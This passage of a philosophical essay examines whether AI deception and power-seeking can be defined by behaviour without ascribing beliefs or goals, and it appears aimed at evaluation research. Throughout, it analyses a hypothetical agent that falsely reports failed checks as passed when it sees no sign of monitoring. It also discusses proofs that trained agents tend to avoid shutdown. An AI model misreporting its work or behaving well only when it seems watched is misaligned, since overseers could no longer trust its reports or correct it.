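Lewis does accept internal finks, in which the stimulus would remove the basis itself. A glass could have one basis for breaking when struck and another for losing that first basis when struck, so he concludes that it could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck. He finds this surprising but unobjectionable. If the retrained agent had a component that *deleted* the old weights whenever an unlogged failure occurred, it would similarly be disposed both to misreport such failures and to report them truthfully.

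For the developer, it matters more whether the false reports would return if later training weakened the suppression. Choi and his critics could agree about this and still disagree about whether the agent has the disposition now. The developer can investigate this by training a copy of the agent on unrelated tasks and then testing it without a log. If the copy misreports, the developer learns that the suppression is fragile without having to decide what the agent wants.

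### Where the system ends

Developers can also suppress false reports without changing the weights, for example by using a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each task. Suppose the reporting agent misreports 60% of unlogged failures with no system prompt, and 10% with a prompt that tells it to report every check exactly. If an output filter then catches 90% of the remaining false reports, readers receive a false report on 1% of unlogged failures.

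If the system is only the weights, the prompt and the filter are part of its surroundings, and they may be masking a disposition to misreport at a rate of 60%. If the system includes the prompt, its rate is 10%, and on Choi's view the prompt can't be masking a disposition of that system because it is internal to it. If the system also includes the filter, its rate is 1%. These rates don't conflict, because they describe three different systems.

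*Finkish Dispositions* discusses a similar case. Willie is a weak man and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will regret it, because he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Lewis thinks the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, because its causal basis is inside the brother. By the same reasoning, if readers get accurate reports only because of the filter, the disposition to give them accurate reports does not belong to the agent alone.

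Some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. Vetter cites Jennifer McKitrick's example of a city that is vulnerable to attack partly because of the defences outside its borders and the position of its enemies. "Safe to release" probably describes a disposition of this kind, since it depends on who will use the system and which safeguards they can remove. "Deceptive" more often describes the agent itself, but a developer could use it for the whole product if the report made this clear.

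None of the repaired analyses specifies which parts belong to the system, so the evaluator has to choose. As with the filter on its own, the choice should depend on which parts customers can remove. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the prompt and the filter, and should then expect a rate closer to 60%.

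## Can the relevant situations be described without mentioning beliefs or goals?

The fourth premise of the generalisation objection is that the only workable rules for extending test results on deception and power-seeking to new situations mention what the system believes or wants. In the 1950s, when some philosophers were trying to define mental states by behaviour, others made a similar claim about people.

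### The circle in definitions of belief

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a believer is disposed to do depends on her other beliefs and desires. This is a problem for a behaviourist who defines believing it will rain as being disposed to take an umbrella when going out. Someone who believes it will rain will leave her umbrella at home if she wants to get wet, or if she thinks the umbrella is broken. The behaviourist can add that she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella works, but then the definition of one belief mentions a desire and another belief. Defining those by behaviour makes the definitions circular, because someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only if she believes it may rain.

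The same would be true of a reporting agent that wanted high ratings. It would write "passed" about a failed check if it believed the reader would never look, but "failed" if it believed the reader would look or rewards people for admitting failures. So wanting high ratings doesn't correspond to any fixed pairing of situations with reports.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define beliefs and desires by behaviour. Ward and colleagues avoid it by fixing the agents' utilities before working out what the agents believe. In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018) concedes that simple behaviourism is worse than its main rival, functionalism, which identifies beliefs by their causal roles. But Paterson argues that a more complex dispositional theory is better than both.

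A behavioural definition of deception doesn't need to define belief, since it only links situations to reports. But it could still be circular in a less direct way. If the agent's reports depend on many beliefs and desires at once, the situations in which it misreports may have nothing in common that we can describe without mentioning those beliefs and desires.

Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state might not show itself in behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain but have learned to suppress every wince and cry. In a more extreme version, they won't even admit to being in pain. A behaviourist could reply that they would cry out if they stopped wanting to hide their pain, but that condition mentions a desire.

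Putnam's case is convincing about pain. The equivalent agent would want to mislead its readers but would not do so in any situation whatever. A behavioural definition would not count this agent as deceptive, and for the release decision that is the right result, since no reader would ever get a false report from it. (Apollo Research's perfectly controlled model is different, because it would misbehave if the controls failed.)

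### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a related problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about what words mean and what thoughts are about. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an alternative to addition called *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

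$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both plus and quus, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Likewise, the truthful policy and the log-dependent policy both fit the agent's 1,000 test reports but differ in other situations. Kripke, however, asks what *makes* it true that she meant plus by "plus", not how we could find out which rule she follows, so his question would remain even if we knew everything about her.

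One natural answer is that she would say "125" if someone asked. Handfield and Bird set out Kripke's three objections to it:

- Someone who forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give a wrong answer. The dispositional account would treat her as correctly following some other rule, so it leaves no room for mistakes.
- A disposition determines what she will answer, whereas a rule determines what she ought to answer.
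- The rule for addition covers numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and she has no disposition to answer correctly about those.

These objections are weaker against a behavioural definition of deception. The result of the check determines what the agent ought to report, so nobody has to work out the correct report from the agent's dispositions. The developer also needs to cover only next month's reports, not infinitely many. The objection about mistakes is more relevant, because a definition should distinguish deception from error. But in the case of the faulty script, the developer could do that by repairing the script.

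On a more careful version of the dispositional answer, a speaker means plus if she would answer "125" to "68 + 57" under ideal conditions, and would add enormous numbers correctly given enough memory and a long enough life. Kripke replies that we have no idea what someone with extra brain matter would say. We could stipulate that in ideal conditions she has the means to carry out her intentions, but those include her intention to mean plus, which the account was supposed to explain. A defender of premise 4 needs to show that the relevant conditions for a disposition to deceive likewise can't be stated without mentioning the system's beliefs or goals.

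Martin and Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, appeal to finks and masks to answer Kripke. On their view, someone who makes a mistake may still be disposed to add correctly, and the mistake happens because something interfered with that disposition. Handfield and Bird accept this when a loud noise makes the person lose her place. But many mistakes come from a poor memory or weak concentration, which are lasting features of the person herself.

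Handfield and Bird compare two men. Joon lacks the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so he mixes some into his milk before drinking it. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes the enzyme itself, so he isn't lactose intolerant, and his enzyme isn't masking anything. Similarly, they argue, a person with a permanently poor memory lacks the disposition to add very long numbers, rather than having it in masked form.

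Martin and Heil could insist that she has it anyway. She would then be disposed to give both the right answer and the wrong one, and they would need a reason to treat one of these dispositions as the rule she is following. Handfield and Bird call this the *privileging problem*. The same problem arises for a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. Anyone who says that its processor follows the rule for addition, while the display and memory merely limit what it can show, has to explain why the processor alone determines the rule, instead of the processor together with the memory. Handfield and Bird think that neuropsychologists may one day answer this question about people, but that defenders of the dispositional account haven't begun to.

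The developer can leave the privileging problem unsolved. It needs two claims, which can both be true: that the reporting agent is truthful when there is a log, and that it often misreports when there is none. The problem returns only if somebody asks which claim describes what the agent is *really* like, such as whether it is an honest agent that goes wrong without a log or a dishonest one that is truthful only because there is a log.

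### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) says that Kripke dismissed the appeal to ideal conditions too quickly, and gives a more general argument against it. He considers theories on which a person means by "horse" whatever she would apply the word to in conditions where she can't be mistaken. These conditions would exclude dark nights, when she might call a cow a horse. Such a theory has to describe conditions that rule out every possible mistake, without mentioning beliefs or meanings. Boghossian argues that no theory can do this.

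In his example, Neil sees a currawong and mistakes it for a magpie. He might do this because he thinks that magpies look like that, or that all the birds nearby are magpies. He might even believe that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Better light would not correct any of these mistakes. The ideal conditions must therefore exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead Neil to mistake a currawong for a magpie, and there seems to be no end to them. To exclude them all in non-mental terms, we would first need a non-mental account of what it is to have each belief, which is what the theory was supposed to provide.

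Philosophers dispute how much this proves. In a pair of papers, Weir sketches a behaviourist account of what thoughts are about, and Miller argues that three distinct arguments in Boghossian's text all fail. Miller concludes that we have to assess theories of ideal conditions case by case. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* takes the number and variety of the exceptions to be the real difficulty, and tries to overcome it for the concept *and*.

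Even if Boghossian is right, a developer's task is easier than defending the theories he attacks. Those theories need conditions that rule out *every* mistake, because a single exception would assign the wrong meaning to a word. A claim about how often an agent misreports can be nearly right despite exceptions. If the developer has overlooked something that matters in one case in a thousand, an estimated rate of 40% would be wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. However, Boghossian's example shows how a condition can become open-ended. What Neil concludes about the bird can depend on almost anything else he believes, and how an agent responds to a failed check might similarly depend on almost anything else it has read.

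### Signs of monitoring

Definitions of deception often need a condition such as "when a false report would serve the agent" or "when nobody is watching". So far, a false report has served the agent when it would earn a higher rating. But suppose the agent also misreports when the truth would lead to repeating a long task or being replaced by a newer version. The developer can add these outcomes to the condition. If a few additions cover all the false reports, the condition is still a list of outcomes and needs no mention of goals. If the developer keeps finding new outcomes to add, they may be tempted to say that the agent misreports whenever that gets it what it wants.

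Both conditions could also refer either to the facts or to how things look to the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that future misaligned power-seeking systems would behave as people prefer only as long as they "predict that human supervisors would penalize them" for misbehaving. This condition depends on what the system predicts, whether or not the supervisors would actually penalize it.

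Suppose the reporting agent misreports 2% of failed checks when the task contains signs of monitoring, such as a notice that an auditor will read the logs, and 40% when it doesn't. Actual monitoring doesn't affect these rates. The developer tests the agent on 1,000 failed checks, sometimes monitoring it secretly and sometimes posting a false notice. The table shows the expected number of false reports.

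| | Signs of monitoring | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is monitoring | 5 of 250 (2%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 105 of 500 (21%) |
| Nobody is monitoring | 5 of 250 (2%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 105 of 500 (21%) |

If the developer sorts the cases by whether anyone was monitoring, the rate of false reports is 21% in both groups, so monitoring doesn't help predict them. Sorting by the signs gives rates of 2% and 40%.

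In ordinary use, the mistake would be harder to notice, because signs usually accompany real monitoring. Suppose signs appear in 90% of monitored tasks and 10% of unmonitored ones. The agent would then misreport 5.8% of monitored failures and 36.2% of unmonitored ones. Someone who saw only these figures could easily conclude that monitoring itself keeps the agent truthful. If the developer then monitored every task secretly, expecting the agent to misreport about 6% of failures, it would misreport 40%.

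People are similar. An employee who steals when she thinks nobody is watching will steal in front of a camera she hasn't noticed, but not in front of a broken one she thinks is working. We explain this by what she *believes* about whether she is being watched. A defender of premise 4 can therefore argue that the stimulus condition for the reporting agent has to be "when it believes that nobody is monitoring".

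### A short list or an open-ended one

Whether we need to mention the agent's beliefs depends on which signs of monitoring affect it. Suppose only three do: the word "audit" in the instructions, a log file in the working folder, and a notice from the compliance department. A simple program could search each task for these signs and predict how often the agent will misreport. "Registers signs of monitoring" would then describe a feature of the input, and we wouldn't need to mention beliefs. The car whose software detects a test bench works the same way.

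Now suppose instead that almost any evidence of monitoring, in any language, has the same effect. The agent reports truthfully if an email mentions that last week's logs were interesting to read, or if a colleague's calendar contains an appointment to review them. Other evidence can cancel these signs. The auditor's notice has no effect if another file shows that the auditor left the company in March, or if the task is dated on a Saturday and the agent has read that nobody audits weekend tasks. The agent now resembles Neil, whose response to the bird depends on what else he believes. No list of words or files would separate the tasks it misreports from the others. In all the truthful cases, the material taken as a whole is evidence that someone is monitoring.

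We can still describe this condition without mentioning the agent's beliefs. The developer could give the same material to several people, ask whether they think someone is monitoring, and sort the tasks by their answers. The condition would mention these people's beliefs, but a behavioural definition only has to avoid ascribing beliefs to the system it classifies.

This method works only if the agent and the people respond to the same evidence in the same way. Suppose the agent wrongly learned in training that nobody monitors tasks written in a certain format. The people would misjudge those tasks until the developer told them about the error. If the developer had to keep correcting them in this way, they would eventually be estimating what someone with the agent's information would conclude. That seems to differ only in wording from estimating what the agent believes.

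A developer can test whether the list is short by writing down the signs found so far and then trying new kinds. If the agent still misreports about 40% of failures when it sees the new signs, they have no effect and the list is probably adequate. If the rate falls to 2% for one new kind after another, the list is open-ended. If the results are mixed, for example because nine out of ten new kinds have no effect, the developer could add the tenth to the list and continue testing.

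Premise 4 is therefore false of an agent that responds to a short list of signs. It is much more plausible for an agent that responds to open-ended evidence, because mentioning a belief may then be the only compact way to describe the condition. That would not settle whether the agent really has the belief.

### Success if the model "tried"

Some researchers use goal-like terms even to define what a system *can* do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a traditional analysis of human abilities, on which someone is able to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. They want to exclude coincidental successes. A language model told to answer "57" to every question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. They also cite experiments on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging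 whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as checking whether the sentences shared words. Its performance fell on examples designed to make those rules fail.

On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. For convenience, they describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying", and they say that their analysis doesn't depend on whether the word is accurate. They also assume, for the purposes of the paper, that language models are not agents.

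They make "trying" precise with a two-part test. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. A model that is adding should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to answer "57" fails the first part. The test allows for failed attempts, because a model can be trying to add and still get the sum wrong.

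We can apply the test to an agent that reports "passed" when a check failed. If the report is directed at misleading the reader, it should change when the input shows that she has already seen the failed check, because a false report could no longer mislead her. It should not change when someone renames the file. An agent that writes "passed" out of habit would write it in both cases. An evaluator needs only to change the input and record the reports, and does not have to decide whether the agent has intentions.

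The *definition* of trying is harder to keep neutral. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour never fully settles which explanation of an output is best, and that evaluators may need to look inside the model. Many philosophers think that explaining an action by its aim ultimately means citing the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions. If they are right, whether the model tried depends on what happens inside it, and the behavioural test provides only evidence that it tried.

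This gives premise 4 some support, but mainly as a claim about capability. An evaluator testing whether a model can deceive has to exclude cases where it didn't try, because otherwise a model that always declined would look incapable. Harding and Sharadin argue that training models on people's preferences between outputs, as developers commonly do, usually makes them less likely to try harmful things but no less able to do them.

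An evaluator can measure a *tendency* to mislead by counting how often readers end up with a false belief. Suppose the agent tries to mislead its readers in 30% of unlogged failures and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so that 27% of unlogged failures produce a false belief. The evaluator can measure the 27% without knowing the other two figures. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting a model's propensity to try, which would help the developer predict what happens if readers start seeing the results of the checks. But the developer could make the same prediction by comparing the agent's reports when the input shows that the reader has seen the check with its reports when it doesn't.

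### Predicting behaviour from goals

Research on power-seeking includes an explicit example of predicting untested behaviour from goals. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem about the best policies for most reward functions. But training shapes an agent's goal, if it has one, so the goal is not a random choice from all possible rewards. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only goals that fit the training.

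They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

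Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that training picked this goal at random from the compatible set. The agent reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. They prove that, under some further assumptions, carrying on earns more reward under most of the compatible goals.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that carrying on leads to a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, and that the agent can stay in any of them indefinitely. With later rewards discounted, staying in a room is worth three times the room's reward. Shutdown gives its reward only once. Under one compatible goal, the rewards are 10 for shutdown, 2 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for both C and the corridor. The best room is worth 6, so the agent shuts down.

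If we swap the rewards for shutdown and A, staying in A is worth 30 and shutdown is worth 2, so the agent carries on. Swapping shutdown's reward with B's or C's has the same effect. Training never involved any of these places, so all three new goals fit the training as well as the original. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour carrying on, and at least three quarters of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With $n$ such rooms, the proportion is at least $n/(n+1)$.

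The prediction depends on the idea that training selects a goal, which then determines what the agent does in other situations. An agent that had learned only a separate habit for each training situation, and chose at random in any other, would shut down half the time, however many rooms the corridor had. Assuming only that *some* reward function fits the agent's behaviour wouldn't be enough, because a function that gives zero reward everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour.

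Goals can provide a rule for projecting from tested cases to untested ones, as premise 4 says, but Krakovna and Kramar's result doesn't show that no other kind of rule would work. The theorem they use comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) and relies on a more general property, retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters easily redirects its choices from one set of options to another. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to a range of procedures, including some that are far from optimal. The parameters needn't be goals, although in Krakovna and Kramar's application they are.

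Krakovna and Kramar assume for simplicity that the agent has a goal, and would like others to investigate how likely this is. They also assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any it met in training. A developer who doubted these assumptions could put copies of the agent in new situations and count how often they avoided shutdown. The predicted behaviour, avoiding shutdown in a situation outside training, can be described without mentioning goals. If the agent turned out to have no goal, the argument for the prediction would fail, but the claim that the agent tends to avoid shutdown would keep its meaning and could still be true.

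## Does consistent behaviour across new situations imply inner states?

An agent that misreports whenever anything suggests that nobody is monitoring it has a much broader disposition than one that misreports only when there is no audit log. Some researchers argue that a system can't behave consistently across so many new situations unless it has states that at least resemble beliefs. If they are right, a definition of deception that covers enough situations may apply only to systems with such states, even if the definition never mentions those states.

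### States that work like beliefs and desires

Thormann defends a version of this claim for deception. He defines two kinds of state, *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, as generalised versions of beliefs and desires. Suppose a system can be in a belief-like state about a claim p and a desire-like state about an outcome q. These count as a g-belief and a g-desire if they meet two conditions:

- *Function*: together, the states function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
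- *Flexibility*: either state can change while the other stays the same, and the system then behaves differently.

A thermostat meets both conditions. A thermostat that measures 17 degrees and has a target of 20 turns the heating on. It would turn the heating off if someone lowered the target to 15, or if the temperature rose to 22. It therefore g-believes that the temperature is 17 degrees and g-desires that it be 20, although it can't have such states about anything except temperature.

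A table does not qualify because it fails the flexibility condition. Its legs have the function of keeping it stable so that people can sit at it, which might satisfy the function condition if we count this as behaviour. But the table can't do anything else, such as remove a leg to keep people away. Some animals' warning calls may also fail the flexibility condition. If a call always makes the animals flee, they have no separate state about the predator that could combine with a different desire.

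Thormann says a state has a function if it exists because of what it does, for instance because designers intended that effect or because it was useful in training. A thermostat whose sensor is stuck at 17 degrees therefore still has g-beliefs, but they are often false.

Thormann's definition also makes a system's history matter. If a random number generator happened to produce the reporting agent's exact weights, the resulting copy would behave identically to the agent in every situation. But the copy's states would have no function, so they would not be g-beliefs or g-desires. Under this definition, even a very broad disposition can only make such states very likely, not guarantee them.

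Thormann uses these states to define *strategic deception*. A system strategically deceives someone about a claim p if all of the following hold:

- The system's behaviour causes her to g-believe p, which is false, or keeps her from g-believing the truth.
- The system g-believes that p is false.
- The behaviour results from the system's g-desire that she g-believe p and its g-belief that the behaviour will have this effect.

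The reporting agent would meet this definition if it g-believed that the check had failed, g-desired that the reader think it had passed, and wrote "passed" because it g-believed that this would convince her. An agent that ends every report with "passed" out of habit would not meet it, nor would one that made an honest error. A thermostat can't deceive strategically because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone else believes.

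Strategic deception can still be very limited. Thormann imagines an AI system that learns in training how each move in a game affects its opponent's beliefs, and makes misleading moves when they improve its chances of winning. This system could deceive, but only about that game.

### Adapting to each reader

Thormann argues that these states make a system more dangerous because it can adapt its deception to what each listener already believes, what evidence she has, and how easily she changes her mind. He thinks a system without such states probably couldn't do this. To adapt to a listener, a system has to carry information about her through its internal states to its output. He thinks it would be a "huge coincidence" if those states existed but did not have this function, and concludes that they are very likely to be g-beliefs and g-desires.

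This argument gives good support to the claim that the states have a function, but weaker support to the claim that they are flexible. Suppose training has given the reporting agent three habits. When a check fails, it gives engineers an invented test log, briefly assures managers that everything is fine, and tells auditors the truth. The agent adapts to its readers because each habit earned high ratings in training. But each type of reader triggers one fixed response, much like the warning calls. The agent has no g-desire that could change while its information about the reader stayed the same.

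An evaluator could test for this by changing the agent's aim, for example by instructing it to get readers to rerun the check. If the agent has separate states for readers and aims, it will probably use what it has registered about each reader to pursue the new aim, perhaps by pointing out an odd result to the engineer. If it has only the three habits, it will probably keep inventing test logs for engineers.

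### World models recovered from behaviour

Computer scientists have proved more exact results about what broad competence requires. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis. They assume that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that matters to the outcome. Somebody then changes the environment, for instance by giving every patient a drug. The agent knows what changed, but has to decide well without further training.

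Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change to its environment in a certain large class, its decisions determine a causal model of that environment in almost all tasks of the kind they study. The model specifies how the variables that matter to the outcome influence one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, they determine an approximate model.

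The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly labelling a patient "infected" or "healthy", and we don't know how common the infection is. We tell the agent that there is a probability q that someone has already cured the patient, and we gradually raise q. If the agent switches from "infected" to "healthy" when q reaches 0.375, the chance of infection at that point must be 50%. Since there is a 62.5% chance that nobody has cured the patient, the usual infection rate must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. We could repeat this after changing other variables, such as exposure to the disease, to find which affect infection.

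In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe them and get from any state to any other, and that the chances of moving between states stay the same. The agent receives goals made up of at most n subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

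Let P be the true chance that a certain action in one state leads to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of this chance, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose the true chance is 20% and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to 101 subgoals. The estimate is then within about 6 percentage points of the true chance. With up to 1,001 subgoals, it is within about 2 points.

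This proof also relies on the point at which an agent changes its choice. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. The agent has to press it 100 times, and first chooses whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is 0 and "at most r" when r is 100. If it changes its choice when r is about 20, the button must open the door about 20% of the time.

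The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the probabilities from its choices. For other agents, the method may work even when the assumptions fail. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

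*General agents contain world models* recovers a world model from an agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do for each goal after each history of events. The title might suggest that the researchers found the model inside the agents, but they didn't need to examine the agents' internal activity. They say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or settle what the agent knows.

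If a world model is just information that someone could recover from an agent's policy, then saying that the agent has one adds nothing to a behavioural definition. A policy fully describes how the agent is disposed to act, so the theorem is about how much information a broad enough set of dispositions contains, and it holds whether or not the agent has a mind.

If a world model is instead something the agent uses when it acts, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has one. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode the information. But a system can carry information without using it, as a tree does with the record of past rainfall in its rings.

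Strategic deception also requires a g-desire, which these theorems don't provide because the researcher chooses the agent's goal. A world model may therefore help to explain how an agent *can* deceive, but not whether it tends to. Suppose two agents are equally good at getting a reader to believe any specified claim, true or false. The same model of how she responds to reports could be recovered from both, even if one only ever received the goal of informing her accurately.

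The reporting agent observes only part of its environment, because it sees its readers' messages but not their thoughts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents with this limitation that perform well on average, rather than on every goal. One result concerns memory. Suppose two tasks end with the same message from the reader, but she mentioned earlier in the first that she reruns most checks, and in the second that she rarely does. The agent has to bet on whether she will rerun the current check, and the true chance is 90% in the first task and 10% in the second.

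If the agent's memory kept no trace of the earlier message, it would have to bet the same way on both tasks, and would win 50% of its bets on average. An agent that made the right bet on each task would win 90%. So an agent that wins more than half of such bets on average must have a memory state that differs between the two tasks.

This result places only a weak requirement on the agent's internal state, which could be a belief about the reader or just a stored copy of her message. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

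All three results start from an agent's performance over a wide range of situations, but a developer has seen the agent in only some of those situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. They assume that the AI has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients like those it has seen, and that it chooses the treatment its world model predicts will work best. Even with these assumptions, two different world models fit the evidence.

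Now suppose the AI treats patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. According to one model, treatment A will work for 20% of them and treatment B for 80%. According to the other, A will work for 80% and B for 40%. We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can at least rule out some options.

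The developer can't use the theorems about world models to fill this gap, because the theorems apply only if the agent also performs well in the untested situations, which is part of what the developer is trying to find out.

### A machine with a stored answer for everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of a certain length in which the machine's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next reply in it. It could talk about anything, but it would only be looking up stored text. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it comes about.

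We can imagine a similar table that lists, for every possible task and reader, a report that would mislead that reader. The table would adapt perfectly to each reader because its programmers designed it to. But it would have no g-desire, because nothing in it could change its aim. Consistent behaviour across situations therefore doesn't logically guarantee beliefs and desires, or even Thormann's simpler versions of them.

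A larger table could have an entry for every combination of goal and history. It would have the same policy as a competent agent, so Richens and colleagues could recover the same world model from it. It might even meet Thormann's definitions, since its stored goal and stored history could each change without the other. Few people would say it believed or wanted anything. Thormann intends his definitions to require this little, because he wants them to apply to AI systems without much controversy.

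Nobody could build such a table. Even if only ten words made sense at each point in a message, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block accepted that the machine was not feasible, but argued that it only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute the view that intelligence simply *is* a disposition to converse sensibly, but we learn little from it about how real systems work.

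A language model with a trillion weights can't store a separate answer to every message. If it responds sensibly to a wide range of new messages, it must use the same parts of the network for many of them. Thormann's argument is therefore stronger for very broad dispositions. Suppose an agent deals with 1,000 kinds of readers and has 50 aims. It would need 50,000 habits if it had a separate one for each combination, but only 1,050 components and a way of combining them if it represented readers and aims separately. Training would probably favour something closer to the smaller arrangement, although it might also produce rules of thumb that work for most readers and fail for the rest.

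Narrow dispositions can fit in a table. If an agent's reports depend only on the result of the check and three signs of monitoring, a table with 16 entries is enough, because there are eight combinations of signs and two possible results. Even if this agent behaves consistently in new tasks, that is no reason to think it has beliefs.

### If the disposition is the belief

Whether a broad disposition amounts to beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several theories of them to *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record their observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. The paper's main examples are agents that other researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited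 every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

On some theories, beliefs and desires are themselves dispositions. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. These definitions refer to each other, so we have to apply them to all of an agent's dispositions at once.

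Interpretationism gives similar results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that we would struggle to explain what the Smallville agent's many conversations had in common if we didn't attribute to it the goal of throwing a party. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable dispositionalist or interpretationist theory. They discuss separately the theories that also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is one of these, and on it a system with the right behaviour and thought processes but no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer.

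If interpretationism is true, having a broad enough disposition to deceive is what it takes to have the relevant beliefs and desires, so the disposition isn't evidence of some further belief or desire. But a developer can define deception by such a disposition without assuming anything about the mind. Similarly, if a glass contains water, it contains H<sub>2</sub>O, but someone who says that it contains water isn't assuming any chemistry. People could tell that a glass contained water long before they knew what water was made of, and an evaluator can count an agent's false reports without a theory of belief.

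But if interpretationism is true, every system with a broad enough disposition to deceive has beliefs and desires. A developer who accepts interpretationism therefore can't say that an agent has this disposition and stay neutral on whether it has beliefs, although a developer with no view on interpretationism can. The conclusion of the generalisation objection would then be true of broad dispositions, but not because of premise 4. The developer could still say which untested situations the definition covers without mentioning beliefs. The agent would have beliefs because it behaved consistently across so many of those situations.

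Interpretationists don't say exactly how broad the disposition has to be. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Daniel Dennett requires that beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. By this standard, the agent with the 16-entry table has no beliefs, because the table fully explains its reports. An agent that responds to almost any evidence of monitoring might well have beliefs. Thormann accepts that interpretationists may also doubt that his thermostat has beliefs or desires, since a simple mechanical explanation of its behaviour may be better.

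### If the disposition is only evidence

Representationalists hold that a belief must be the right kind of internal state, so on their view Block's machine would have no beliefs, however well it conversed. Two agents might misreport in exactly the same situations, one because it represents its reader as easy to convince and the other because it has a large collection of habits. A behavioural definition would count both as deceptive, but if representationalism is true, this would not imply that either has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schwitzgebel's 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism.

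Behaviour can still be good evidence of a belief, particularly when producing it without the belief would take an enormous number of habits, but researchers also have to look inside the system. Part of this is easy with a language agent, because its goal can be written in plain text. The Smallville agent's goal was a sentence in a file, so someone could delete it and see whether the party planning stopped.

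Such a state is harder to find in a neural network, but Thormann describes two relevant experiments. Yang and colleagues instructed models to answer honestly or lie about true and false statements, and all four combinations produced distinguishable patterns of activity. When they replaced the patterns in the final layers of a lying model with those from honest answers, the model answered honestly. Zhu and colleagues gave a model stories in which a character comes to believe something. Using a probe, they could decode from the model's activity both what the character believed and what was true.

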